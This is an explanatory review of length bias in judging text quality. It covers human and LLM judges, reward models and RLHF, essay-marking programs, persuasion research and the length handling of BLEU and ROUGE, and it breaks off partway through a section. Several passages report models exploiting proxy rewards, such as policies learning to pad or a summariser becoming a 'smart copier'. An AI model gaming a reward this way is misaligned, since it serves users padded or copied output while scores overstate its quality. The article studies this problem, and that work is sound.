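# Verbosity as a confound in evaluation and preference labelling, before and after RLHF

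## What does it mean for length to confound a judgement of quality?

Length bias is the tendency of a person, metric or model to give a text's length more weight in scoring than the content justifies. In work on language models, it usually favours the longer text. Developers use such scores to rank finished systems and to train new ones, so the bias can end up in the systems themselves. Researchers who built search engines were already working on a version of this problem in the early 1990s.

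Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. One answer is "About ten minutes, counting from when the water boils." Another begins by saying that boiling eggs is a useful kitchen skill and that many people enjoy a firm yolk, gives the same instruction, then repeats the time and wishes the reader a good breakfast. The extra words are verbosity, meaning length that adds no useful content. A judge asked to pick the better answer chooses the longer one, perhaps because it looks more thorough. The record of that choice, called a preference label, contains the question, the two answers and the winner, but not the judge's reason.

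### From labels to scores

One such label does little harm, but developers collect them in bulk. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes how preference labels are used to train a model that summarises Reddit posts. The researchers began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example responses, here summaries written by the posts' own writers. Hired labellers then compared pairs of summaries and chose the better one. The researchers used about 64,000 of these labels to train a reward model, which takes a post and a summary and returns a single number. Finally, the summarising model, or policy, wrote new summaries, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy towards higher scores. A KL penalty lowered the reward as the policy moved away from the SFT model it had started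 from. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The reward model normally rests on a simple assumption about how labels arise. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training looks for the r that makes the observed labels most probable. If the longer response won more often than not, for whatever reason, then an r that rises with length will fit the labels better than a constant one. Newer methods skip the reward model and, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, update the policy directly on the preference data. They still learn from the same labels.

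Human labellers are slow and expensive, so developers often use an LLM judge instead, a language model that scores or compares other models' responses. In AlpacaEval, a benchmark that Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) describe in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, the system under test and a fixed baseline model each answered 805 instructions. For each instruction, a version of GPT-4 gave the probability that it preferred the tested system's answer. The average of those probabilities is the system's win rate, an estimate of how often its answer is preferred.

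### Why the longer answer wins

A longer answer may contain more information, and a judge who prefers it for that reason has judged well. In the Reddit experiment, the policies trained on human feedback wrote longer summaries than the human-written references. Labellers rated these policies above the purely supervised models on every dimension, most of all on coverage, which is how much of the important information a summary keeps.

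The judge may also use length as a cue instead of reading the response, as seems to have happened with the egg. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested LLM judges for this by separating length from content. In 50 pairs, one response was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and the right verdict was a tie. In 25 further pairs, one response was a truncated copy, so the longer one really was more complete. Each judge's score on the padded pairs was the share of verdicts for the longer response minus the share for the shorter. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, while GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter response at −0.12. On the truncated pairs, all five judges in the study chose the complete response at least 88% of the time. So a judge can be good at noticing missing content and still favour padding. One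 could defend the Llama and Gemini verdicts by arguing that a response can't nearly triple in length without gaining something of value. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores will become outdated sooner than the test design.

A less obvious possibility is that length merely accompanies a better system. A strong model might make few mistakes and also happen to write long answers. If careful judges prefer its answers for their accuracy, longer answers will win more often even though their length didn't influence the judges.

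The usual way to measure a reward model's preference for length is to subtract its average score for short responses from its average score for long ones. This can mislead, because the difference also reflects anything else that distinguishes the long responses from the short. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) instead asked a language model to rewrite each response, changing only its length, and then to rewrite the result back to the original length. They compared the two rewrites with each other because the rewriter also fixes typos and formatting, and a comparison with the original response would attribute the effect of those fixes to length.

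Reber and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that detects positive sentiment in film reviews, where they had good reason to expect that length would have no effect. As they selected reviews so that the long ones were more and more often positive, the simple subtraction gave a growing estimate of the effect of length, while the double rewrite's estimate stayed near zero. On several leading reward models of the time, the double rewrite also gave much smaller estimates than the subtraction did. They suggest that "length bias" in reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive measurement, which seriously challenges the practice of inferring bias from a correlation alone. Their results do not settle the matter for RLHF, because they measured reward models in isolation and, as they acknowledge, did not test whether the effect carries over to models trained against them.

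Greater length justifies a higher score only when it adds content. When judges treat length itself as a cue to quality, a writer can raise the score by padding, which doesn't help the reader. When better systems happen to write longer answers, their high scores are deserved, but length isn't the reason, and a developer who rewarded length because of the correlation would train a model to pad. A useful test is whether the score would change if the answer grew but its content stayed the same. *One Bias After Another* (2026) sets a similar target for reward models on mathematics questions, where the reward may vary with length overall but should not depend on it once the correctness of the answer is fixed. People can still disagree about the right length because, as Stiennon and colleagues point out, a summarising task has to specify how to trade conciseness against coverage.

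### Confounder or mediator

Stiennon and colleagues call length "a confounding factor", and the term is still in use. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes human preference judgements as systematically confounded by output length, though a strict statistician would object to the word.

In the strict sense, a confounder is typically a common cause of the exposure (the supposed cause) and the outcome. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives an example from preference data. Medical experts ask about niche topics, which draw complex answers full of jargon, and they also tend to like detailed answers. If the people who write the prompts also judge the answers, their expertise affects both which answers are compared and which one wins. *On the definition of a confounder* (VanderWeele and Shpitser, 2013) proposes a formal definition, under which the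 variable must precede the exposure. It must also belong to some set of variables that removes the confounding when an analyst adjusts for all of them, but no longer does so if any is dropped.

If the exposure is the system that wrote the answer and the outcome is the label, length is a mediator rather than a confounder, because the system produces the length, which then affects the label. The medical guide *Common mistakes in biostatistics* makes the same distinction, placing mediators on the causal pathway and confounders off it. Dubois and colleagues list length among the "known confounders" of automatic evaluation, but then model it as an undesirable mediator, with the system affecting the verdict both directly and through length.

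The distinction between a confounder and a mediator matters because adjusting for a confounder removes an error and leaves the effect the analyst wants to measure, while adjusting for a mediator removes part of that effect. If one system writes longer answers because it covers more, holding length equal removes some of the credit it should get for that coverage.

The common usage is nearly right, though, if we treat the quality of the answer, rather than the system, as the exposure. The system is then a common cause, since it determines both how good its answers are and how long they are, and length sways the judge. This creates what statisticians call a back-door path, which runs from quality back to the system, forward to length, and on to the label. Holding length fixed blocks that path. This is probably what most researchers have in mind. It works as long as quality does not itself make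 answers longer, a condition that fails when the longer answer has more in it. In this field's looser, everyday sense, a confound is a factor that varies along with the thing being measured and also affects the score, so that an evaluator mistakes its effect for the effect of that thing.

### Scope and verbosity

In document retrieval, a search engine that ranks documents by how often they contain the query's words will favour long documents, which have more room for every word. Robertson and Walker (1994), in *Some Simple Effective Approximations to the 2–Poisson Model for Probabilistic Weighted Retrieval*, proposed two reasons why a document might be long. Under the scope hypothesis, the document covers more material, and in the extreme case it is several unrelated short documents joined together. Under the verbosity hypothesis, it covers the same material as a short document but uses more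 words.

The choice matters because each hypothesis calls for a different correction. Robertson and Walker worked mostly with verbosity, and gave each query word a weight proportional to

tf / (k × d/Δ + tf),

where tf is the number of times the word occurs in the document, d is the document's length, Δ is the average length in the collection, and k is a constant that they set by trial, at around 1 to 2. Take k = 1. A document of average length with four occurrences gets 4/5, or 0.8. A document twice as long that says everything twice has eight occurrences and gets 8/10, again 0.8, so padding earns it nothing. But consider a document that is twice as long because someone has attached an unrelated article to the end. It still has four occurrences and gets 4/6, about 0.67, although it contains everything that the short document does. A correction built for verbosity penalises scope.

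Robertson and Walker thought that real collections probably mix the two, and that a single long document may do so too. Other researchers later reported statistical evidence for a form of the scope hypothesis, that longer documents are more likely to be relevant. *Revisiting the Relationship between Document Length and Relevance* traced that evidence to test collections in which assessors had not judged every document. Preference labels call for the same caution, because a correlation between length and success may come from how the data were assembled.

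### How a small preference becomes a lead

Take two systems of equal quality. System A gives the longer answer in 80% of pairs, and judges choose the longer answer 60% of the time, whoever wrote it. A wins when its answer is longer and the judge prefers the longer one, and also when its answer is shorter and the judge prefers the shorter one:

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56.

A wins 56% of comparisons with no advantage in quality. More generally, if A's answer is longer in a share p of pairs and judges choose the longer answer with probability q, A's win rate is ½ + 2(p − ½)(q − ½). The lead disappears if p or q is ½. It is largest when A's answer is always longer, and A then wins 60% of comparisons, the same rate at which these judges choose the longer answer.

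Collecting more comparisons does not remove the bias from length. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so a 56% win rate is nearly four standard errors above an even split and looks like a solid result. But A could still win most of the comparisons even if it were slightly worse than its rival.

### Three measures

Length heuristic accuracy is the share of preference labels predicted correctly by always choosing the longer response. In the example above it is 60%. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, computed it for three datasets and found 55.7% for WebGPT, where people compared answers to open-ended questions, 59.6% for answers from the Stack Exchange sites, where upvotes decided the winner, and 63.1% for RLCD. In RLCD, nobody compared the two responses. A model wrote one under a prompt that steered it towards helpfulness and the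 other under a prompt that steered it away, and the prompts determined the label. The skew towards length must therefore come from how the model writes when prompted to be helpful. A figure above 50% shows that longer responses win more often, but it does not establish the reason.

When a judge or reward model gives numerical scores, one can calculate how those scores correlate with length among answers to the same prompt. Singhal and colleagues sampled eight responses to each prompt, took the Pearson correlation between length and reward within each set, and averaged over the prompts. Pooling responses across prompts would have confused the result, because some questions need longer answers than others. A value of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect one. Their standard reward model for WebGPT reached 0.72, although the WebGPT labels had the weakest skew of the three datasets,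 so a reward model can favour length strongly even when the labels it learns from favour it only mildly.

The length-controlled win rate is an estimate of what the win rate would be if both systems wrote responses of equal length. In the worked example it is 50%, because the two systems differed only in length. Dubois and colleagues obtain it from a regression on the judge's past verdicts. The rate is hypothetical, because the systems never wrote equal-length responses for the judge to compare.

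## Did longer texts score better before RLHF existed?

Longer texts often scored better before RLHF existed. Teachers were already giving longer essays higher marks in the 1960s, and designers of automatic metrics for translations and summaries had to decide how to treat length years before anyone trained a language model on preference labels. No reward model had shaped the texts being scored, so RLHF can't have caused any preference for length in those scores.

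### Essays and marks

Automated essay marking began with Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, Page uses "trins", for intrinsic, to mean the qualities that interest a human marker, such as apt choice of words. He uses "proxes", for approximations, to mean the things a computer can count in their place, such as the number of words in an essay.

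In the first trial, at least four teachers independently judged each of 272 essays by American pupils in grades 8 to 12. The computer measured 30 proxes in each essay, including the numbers of commas, spelling errors and words, and a regression found the weights that best predicted the teachers' judgements. Essay length alone correlated with the judgements at 0.32, so it accounted for about a tenth of their variation (0.32 squared). Average word length had a stronger correlation, at 0.51, as did the spread of word lengths, at 0.53. But the number of words had the largest weight in the regression, so among essays alike on the other 29 proxes, longer ones still got higher marks. That comparison did not hold content fixed, because none of the proxes measures whether an argument makes sense.

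Together the 30 proxes correlated with the teachers' judgements at 0.71. When Page fitted the weights on 138 essays and applied them to 138 others, the computer agreed with individual teachers about as well as the teachers agreed with one another. In a further study, eight teachers rated each of 256 essays on five traits, and the same surface counts predicted the ratings for ideas (0.72) and creativity (0.71) slightly better than those for mechanics (0.69). These correlations are consistent with two explanations: pupils with good ideas may also use longer words and write more, or teachers may respond to surface features even when they believe they are rating the ideas.

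Forty years later, the same question became a public dispute after the SAT, an American college admission test, added a 25-minute essay in March 2005. In *SAT Essay Test Rewards Length and Ignores Errors*, Winerip (2005) reported that Les Perelman, a director of undergraduate writing at MIT, had counted the words in all 54 graded samples published by the College Board, which runs the test. Essays of about 100 words got the lowest mark, 1, and essays of about 400 words got the highest, 6. Perelman estimated that someone marking by length alone would be right more than 90% of the time. When Winerip held up an essay too far away to read, Perelman still guessed its mark. In an interview carried by Connecticut Public (2005), Perelman called the correlation between length and mark the highest he had ever seen in test data.

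The samples probably exaggerated the correlation between length and score. The College Board used them to show markers and students what each mark looks like, so they were likely to be clearer cases than ordinary essays, with the ends of the scale well represented. Both features raise a correlation.

Kobrin, Deng and Shaw, three of the College Board's own researchers, replied with a much larger sample. *Does Quantity Equal Quality?* analysed 2,820 essays from the first three sittings of the new test. Two readers had marked each essay from 1 to 6, and the two marks added up to a score between 2 and 12. Word count correlated with that score at 0.62 and explained 39% of its variation. The correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.68 across the six essay questions. The essays averaged 290 words, and given how widely lengths and scores varied, the overall correlation works out at roughly one extra point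 for every 77 extra words.

Kobrin and colleagues took this as a partial rebuttal, since 0.62 is well below what Perelman had claimed. They pointed to a 220-word essay that scored 11, and argued that students need a certain length to develop a point of view, which is one of the qualities markers are supposed to reward. This defence is fair, but the study did not control for content, so it can't show how much of the 39% it explains. They recommended an experiment with essays on the same topic that use the same examples and differ only in length.

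In their data, markers may have responded to more than content. About 84% of the essays reached the second page of the answer booklet, and these averaged 7.4, against 5.3 for the rest. Word count accounted for most of that gap, but after adjustment for it the averages were still 7.2 and 6.5. Large handwriting or wide spacing can push an essay onto the second page without adding words, so looking longer may also have raised scores. Some of the remaining gap may instead reflect an imperfect adjustment, especially among the very short essays.

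The other hint comes from the rest of the writing section, which had 49 multiple-choice questions. Word count correlated with the score for the whole section at only 0.42, and the correlation with the multiple-choice part alone was presumably lower, since the essay counted towards the section score. If length were mainly a sign of general writing skill, one would expect it to predict both parts well. A defender of the essay could reply that multiple-choice questions don't test the ability to develop an argument, which takes space.

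The link between length and marks also depends on how long students have to write. In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, Perelman combined College Board reports, another researcher's study and his own tests at MIT. Length accounted for about 40–60% of the variation in marks when students had 25 minutes, about 20% when they had an hour, and 10% or less when they had 72 hours. For a set of untimed psychology essays with a 1,250-word limit, the figure was 1.7%. Perelman concluded that length dominates when students write quickly about something they have barely considered.

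These figures may not mean that markers become less biased when students have more time. A student who writes twice as much as another in 25 minutes has shown real fluency, but fluency is less of an advantage over three days. A word limit also reduces the differences in length. If every essay is close to 1,250 words, length can't explain much of the variation in marks, however much the marker likes long essays.

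Comparing students of equal ability is more informative. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) made this comparison using 2,389 English essays, each written in 30 minutes by upper-secondary students in Germany and Switzerland. Trained raters marked the essays on the scale of the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. The researchers estimated each student's proficiency from school grades, reading and listening tests, and the student's own view of their writing. Proficiency and background variables explained 38% of the variation in marks, and adding length raised this to 62%. More proficient students tended to write longer essays, but the correlation was only 0.36.

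So length was linked to scores well beyond what general proficiency explained, either because it reflected quality or because it swayed the raters. Fleckenstein and colleagues point out that their estimate of proficiency left out vocabulary, grammar and writing skill in the student's first language. Students strong in these could write both longer and better texts.

They then ran an experiment in which the preference reversed. Each of 84 trainee teachers marked nine essays from a pool of 45. The pool had equal numbers of short, medium and long essays at each of three marks given by experts. On a scale of 0 to 5, the trainees gave the short essays an average of 3.11, the medium ones 2.78 and the long ones 2.70. The gap was widest among the weakest essays, where short ones averaged 2.33 and long ones 1.49.

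This may not be a bias against length, because the design held the experts' marks constant rather than the quality of the essays. Suppose the experts had added half a mark for length. A long essay they marked 3 would then deserve 2.5, while a short essay with the same mark would deserve the full 3, and an unbiased reader would prefer the short one. Fleckenstein and colleagues reject this explanation because they find it implausible that novices would be less biased than trained raters. That does not seem so implausible, given that they also cite two earlier comparisons in which experienced raters' marks followed length slightly more closely than novices' did. Their other explanation, that expectations differ by genre, is more convincing. The professional raters had learned to mark timed argumentative essays, where developing a point takes space, whereas teachers also read texts such as e-mails,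 where a long text may just ramble.

### What the marking programs learned

Developers fitted marking programs to human marks. Educational Testing Service (ETS), which produces the TOEFL, built one called e-rater. Burstein and Chodorow's *Automated Essay Scoring for Nonnative English Speakers* reports that e-rater agreed with human readers about 92% of the time, as often as human readers agreed with each other. A program could do well on this measure by learning how markers respond to length, so the figure alone is not strong evidence that e-rater could judge writing.

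In *Beyond Essay Length*, Chodorow and Burstein (2004) then checked how much of the program's success on TOEFL essays came from length. The 1999 version explained little of the variation in human scores beyond what essay length already predicted. The 2001 version did significantly better and depended less on length, because it relied more on topical content and on vocabulary complexity and diversity. According to Fleckenstein and colleagues, a formula in the same study that used only the number of words and its square explained 53% of the variation in human ratings. The squared term lets the benefit of extra words shrink as an essay grows.

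A scoring program can depend on word count without measuring it directly. According to Perelman, a later version of e-rater measured "organization" by the number of discourse elements in an essay, such as a thesis, main points and a conclusion, and "development" by the average number of words in each. Multiplying the two gives roughly the essay's word count. Two ETS researchers found both features so closely tied to length that they could replace both with the word count.

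High agreement with human judges is therefore weak evidence that a program has learned to judge quality. Perelman quotes two researchers in the field, Attali and Burstein, who conceded that scoring by length alone could agree with human markers almost as well as the markers agreed with each other. They also conceded that such a system would clearly not be valid. The same doubt applies to a reward model checked only against preference labels.

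### Longer messages and more arguments

None of these essay studies varied length alone, but psychologists studying persuasion came closer. In *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Preisler, 1985), 120 students at the University of Wisconsin, Milwaukee, read an invented interview in which a graduate student argued against preserving the environment. Each student read three arguments, which were either strong, with evidence from credible sources, or weak, and had either a long or a short wording. The long arguments averaged about 160 words, and the short ones averaged 83 words if strong and 71 if weak.

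The two wordings gave essentially the same information, although the long one had somewhat more detail. Students in a pretest rated them similar in strength and equally easy to follow. This controls content much more tightly than any comparison of different people's essays.

One or two weeks before the reading, the students had listed what they knew about preserving the environment and what they had done to help, with two minutes for each list. Wood and colleagues divided them into three groups by the number of items they listed. The researchers expected students who could recall little to rely on surface cues such as length, reasoning that people learn from experience to associate long messages with strong ones.

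The long version was more persuasive than the short one for the 39 students who knew least. On a 15-point scale where higher numbers meant less support for preservation, they averaged about 5.4 after the long version and 3.9 after the short one, with strong and weak arguments combined. The 40 who knew most averaged about 3.5 and 3.4. Length made almost no difference to them, but the strength of the arguments did. Among those who knew least, weak arguments were slightly more persuasive than strong ones, though that difference was not statistically significant.

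The contrast between the groups is less certain than it appears from these averages, because a direct test of whether the effect of length depended on prior knowledge was not statistically significant, and each combination of conditions had only 8 to 14 students. The experiment does support the narrower finding that extra wording can persuade people who know little about a subject.

Length had no detectable effect on how valid the students judged the arguments to be, even though it changed the opinions of those who knew least. Students did rate the speaker as more expert when the message was long, but mostly the well-informed students, whose opinions length had hardly affected. So people may not be able to report how length influenced them, and asking a labeller whether an answer's arguments are sound won't necessarily reveal why the labeller preferred it.

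Adding arguments differs from adding words to the same arguments. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave students either six arguments or two, from a likable or an unlikable speaker. Among students who expected to discuss the topic at a later session, six arguments changed opinions significantly more than two did, and the speaker's likability made no difference. The other students were influenced by likability but not by the number of arguments. In Robertson and Walker's terms, six arguments have more scope than two, and only the readers with a reason to pay attention responded to the added scope.

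This doesn't fit neatly with the idea that inattentive people use length as a shortcut, since the less involved students should then have favoured six arguments as well. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* summarises earlier findings that more arguments do work better on uninvolved people, while for involved people the effect depends on the arguments' quality. In the paper's own experiment, students read nine arguments or three, and the researchers raised involvement by letting some students vote on the questions in their final examination. Neither the number of arguments nor involvement had a significant main effect on any outcome.

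The persuasion experiments thus give only limited evidence of a general preference for length. They mainly show that the effect of length depends on who is reading and what the extra words contain. A judge who knows the subject may reward an extra argument and ignore extra wording, while one who doesn't may do the reverse.

### Articles and votes online

Online readers and volunteer editors produced far more quality ratings than teachers could. In *Size Matters*, Blumenstock (2008) proposed word count as a measure of Wikipedia article quality and found that it significantly outperformed earlier, more complex methods. Blumenstock classified any article of more than 2,000 words as "featured", the status Wikipedia gives its best articles.

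This comparison did not hold content fixed, which is fine because its purpose was prediction. An encyclopedia article usually grows because people keep working on it, and the same people add sources and correct mistakes. Prediction is also easy in a collection full of very short articles, nearly all of which a reader could rule out at a glance. The rule would be much less useful for choosing between two thorough articles, and none of this suggests that an editor could improve an article by padding it.

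Votes on question-and-answer sites are closer to modern preference labels, because the answers being compared respond to the same question. In the 100,000 Stack Exchange pairs that Singhal and colleagues analysed, the longer answer won about 60% of the time, but the answers again differed in content as well as length. A longer answer may include working code or cover an exception that the shorter one missed. Votes also build up over time, so an early answer may have an advantage unrelated to its text.

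We can put the essay results on the same scale. If lengths and scores both follow a normal distribution and correlate at r, then the longer of two texts picked at random has the higher score with probability

½ + arcsin(r)/π.

The correlation of 0.62 for SAT essays corresponds to a length heuristic accuracy of about 71%, and the correlation of 0.32 in the first Project Essay Grade trial corresponds to about 60%. These figures are approximate because essay marks are whole numbers, which produces ties. Still, Stack Exchange voters followed length about as closely as the markers in the Project Essay Grade trial did, and less closely than SAT markers.

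### Translations that are too short

Once machines were writing the texts, researchers wanted scores they could compute without paying a judge for every sentence. In 2002, researchers at IBM proposed BLEU, which became the usual choice for machine translation. BLEU compares a system's output with one or more human translations, called references. It first computes precision, the share of the output's words that also occur in a reference, and does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. A word or sequence can match only as many times as it occurs in a reference, so extra repetitions of a correct word don't raise the score.

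Precision alone favours short outputs, because a system can leave out every word it is unsure of. BLEU therefore multiplies precision by a brevity penalty, BP:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

where BP = 1 if c > r, and BP = e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r.

Here p₁ to p₄ are the precisions for sequences of one to four words, c is the length of the output and r is the length of the reference.

Suppose the reference is "The committee will publish its full report on Friday morning", which has ten words. A system that outputs only "The committee will publish its" has perfect precision, since every word and every sequence occurs in the reference. Without the penalty it would score 1, the maximum. With c = 5 and r = 10, the penalty is e^(1 − 2), so the score is about 0.37. If the system outputs the first eight words, ending at "report on", the penalty is e^(−0.25) and the score rises to about 0.78.

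BLEU needs no separate penalty for outputs that are too long, because the extra words lower precision. If a system gives the whole 10-word reference and adds "as far as we know", only 10 of its 15 words match. The precisions for longer sequences also fall, to 9/14, 8/13 and 7/12, and BLEU comes to about 0.63. Normally, the lengths c and r are totals over a whole test set, so a system can make up for a translation that is too short with one that is too long.

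The brevity penalty corrects the evaluation score, but the system uses a separate scoring rule to choose what to write. As Singhal and colleagues explain, a text generator scores an output by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), each given the input and the tokens before it. Because no probability is above 1, adding tokens can lower the product but never raise it. The same arithmetic matters when a model chooses among ready-made answers by their likelihood.

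Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.8 to each of the ten words in a correct translation and 0.8 to stopping after the last. The whole translation then has a probability of 0.8¹¹, or about 0.086. If the model also assigns a probability of 0.1 to stopping before the first word, the empty output scores higher than the correct translation. A quick search that builds the sentence one likely word at a time will never find the empty output, but an exhaustive search will return it, so better search can produce worse translations.

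Scoring each output by the geometric mean of its per-step probabilities is one remedy, but it can reward padding. The correct translation then scores 0.8, and the empty output still scores 0.1. If the model continues after the correct translation with twenty more words, the first might have a probability of only 0.1 but open a stock phrase, so that the other nineteen words and the stop at the end each have a probability of 0.95. The padded output then averages about 0.84, which beats the correct translation. Both scoring rules use the same model probabilities and differ only in how they combine them.

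### Summaries that are too long

A summary should include the main points, so it seems natural to score it by how much of a human summary it recovers. This measure is called recall, and ROUGE, a family of metrics from 2004, was originally built around it. ROUGE-1 recall is the number of matching words divided by the number of words in the reference, and other versions count longer sequences.

That calculation does not include the length of the system's own summary. An extra word raises the score if it matches something new in the reference and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A system that copied out the entire source document would probably get a very high score without summarising anything. Comparing systems by recall is therefore safe only if their summaries are about the same length, for instance because the evaluator cuts them all off at the same point.

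Many evaluators use the F1 score instead, which combines recall with precision. If m words match, the summary has c words and the reference has r, then

F1 = 2m / (c + r).

Because c is in the denominator, words that match nothing lower F1. Adding text still raises F1 whenever the share of added words that match exceeds m/(c + r), which is half the current score. For example, a 20-word summary that matches 6 words of a 30-word reference has an F1 of 0.24, so adding text helps if more than about one new word in eight matches. Common words such as "the" and "of" could supply many of those matches, so a weak summary may gain from extra text that says very little. The threshold rises with the score, so higher-scoring summaries gain less from padding.

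The sentence about the committee can be a reference for a summary or a translation. The table shows the scores of three outputs compared with it: its first five words, its first eight words, and all ten words followed by "as far as we know".

| Output | BLEU without brevity penalty | BLEU | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First five words | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| First eight words | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
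| Ten words plus padding | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The padded output ranks last on precision alone and first on recall. The eight-word output scores best on both BLEU and F1, even though it omits the day the report will appear. The direction of the length bias depends on the scoring rule, so tuning a system to one of these scores would teach it to write shorter or longer outputs accordingly.

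## How did the first RLHF projects find the problem, and what did they do about it?

BLEU and ROUGE reward whatever their formulas count. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) instead used a reward learned from people's choices to train a 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2 on four tasks. Two tasks were to continue a story in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, and the other two were to summarise news articles or Reddit posts. The problem with the summaries was copying rather than length, but labellers seem to have rewarded a feature that was easy to check, which is also a cause of length bias.

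### Copied sentences

Each labeller read a text and picked the best of four summaries. The written instructions asked for a summary that was useful, accurate about the important points and clear on its own. They counted it as a fault if a summary included information that was not in the original text, but did not mention length.

Length could hardly vary anyway. The model wrote at most 75 tokens, and labellers saw only summaries with a line break between the 55th and 75th token, cut off at that break. During reinforcement learning, a summary without such a break got a fixed score of −1. The researchers used a similar rule for the story continuations, with a full stop in place of the line break. They said this rule was meant to make labelling easier, so the control of length was probably a by-product.

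After training on 60,000 labels, the model had become what Ziegler and colleagues call a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written references in 96% of comparisons on Reddit and 84% on news. But they preferred an even cruder baseline, which just copied the first three sentences of the text, to the trained model by 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news.

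One explanation is that copying is an easy way to be accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, 26 of the RLHF model's summaries were accurate for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained only on the human references. They had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. But accuracy didn't seem to explain why labellers also preferred copied sentences to summaries that people had written. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that there was a "mismatch" between the quality they wanted the model to learn and what the labellers judged. A labeller who mainly checks for copying can work quickly, and the researchers failed to catch this because they were collecting labels while the model trained.

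The labellers may have had better reasons than this suggests. Stiennon and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, returned to the question a year later with new labellers. On a scale of 1 to 7, these labellers gave the first three sentences of a news article 6.23 on average and the reference summary 5.54. The copied sentences were about 50% longer, at 475 characters against 314. The researchers used a linear regression to estimate what the copied sentences would have scored at the references' average length, and got 5.68, so length accounts for about 0.55 of the 0.69-point gap.

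Stiennon and colleagues also read the 20 cases, in a sample of 143, where a labeller had preferred the copied sentences to the reference by at least three points. The reference left out a key point in 13 cases, often because its writer had assumed that readers would see the headline, and contained information that was not in the article in 10. They decided that the labellers had judged these cases reasonably. This shows that a preference can look like the result of a shortcut and still be mostly sound, but it doesn't fully clear the labellers of 2019, who worked under looser supervision and saw a version of the baseline that the researchers sometimes cut to two sentences.

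### Setting the lengths equal

For their main experiment, on Reddit posts, Stiennon and colleagues supervised the labelling much more closely. They collected labels in large batches, trained every labeller and answered questions in a shared chat room. The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance. Conciseness came fifth, after capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy and serving the post's purpose.

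The researchers also limited length from the start by keeping only posts whose reference summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens. This and some smaller filters reduced the dataset from 287,790 posts to 123,169. They mainly wanted to reduce the effect of length on judgements of quality. They had also noticed that models trained on feedback tended to write close to the upper limit, and they wanted enough references of similar length for a fair comparison.

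A range of 24 to 48 tokens still lets one summary be twice as long as another. The feedback models wrote longer summaries than the references because, as Stiennon and colleagues explain, labellers preferred them. To estimate how much this had helped, they fitted a logistic regression to the labels with two inputs, the identity of each policy and the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths. It can be written as

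P(A preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B + β × log(L_A / L_B)),

where s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two policies, L_A and L_B are the lengths of their summaries, and β measures how strongly labels follow length. The log ratio is zero when the lengths are equal, and it changes sign when A and B swap places, so neither position has an advantage. To get a length-controlled preference, the researchers set the log ratio to zero, which leaves σ(s_A − s_B).

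As an invented example, suppose the fit gives a strength difference of 0.62 and a β of 0.9, and A's summaries are 30% longer than B's. Length then adds 0.9 × ln(1.3), or about 0.24, to the strength difference, so the predicted preference for A is σ(0.86), or about 70%. At equal lengths it would be σ(0.62), or about 65%.

Labellers preferred summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the reference summaries about 70% of the time. Controlling for length lowered this to about 65%. Length also explained about a third of the gap between this model and the supervised model of the same size.

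The correction closed a third of the gap, and the feedback model's loss of five points probably accounts for only part of that. Before the correction, labellers preferred the summaries of a supervised model with about 13 billion parameters to the references 43% of the time. If the supervised model with 6.7 billion parameters did about as well, the gap was around 27 points, and a third of it is 9. The other 4 points would come from the supervised model, whose score rises under the correction if its summaries were shorter than the references. When both models summarised news articles, the supervised model's summaries were shorter than the feedback model's, averaging 127 characters against 175.

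So most of the improvement from human feedback remained after the correction for length. The feedback model also scored above the supervised one at every summary length the researchers plotted. Length explains a third of the improvement, but that figure is probably closer to an upper limit on the effect of padding than an estimate of it, because the regression doesn't measure content and, in summaries of up to 48 tokens, extra words often add a fact about the post.

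The regression also assumes that extra length raises ratings equally for every policy, but the ratings of news summaries suggest it doesn't. An extra 100 characters went with a rating 0.87 points higher for the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model, which wrote short summaries, and 0.14 points higher for the references. Stiennon and colleagues inferred that their model would have scored even better on news if it had written longer summaries. They therefore treated length as a confounder in one experiment and as a possible improvement in another. This is defensible, since the Reddit summaries had a tight length limit and the news summaries were much shorter than their references.

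### What the reward model learned about length

Stiennon and colleagues also tested the reward model itself. They asked labellers to edit summaries to improve them. Other labellers then chose between the original and the edited version without knowing which was which. Because every edit was meant as an improvement, a good judge should usually choose the edited version, whether it is longer or shorter than the original. The table shows how often people chose the edited version and how often two reward models gave it the higher score.

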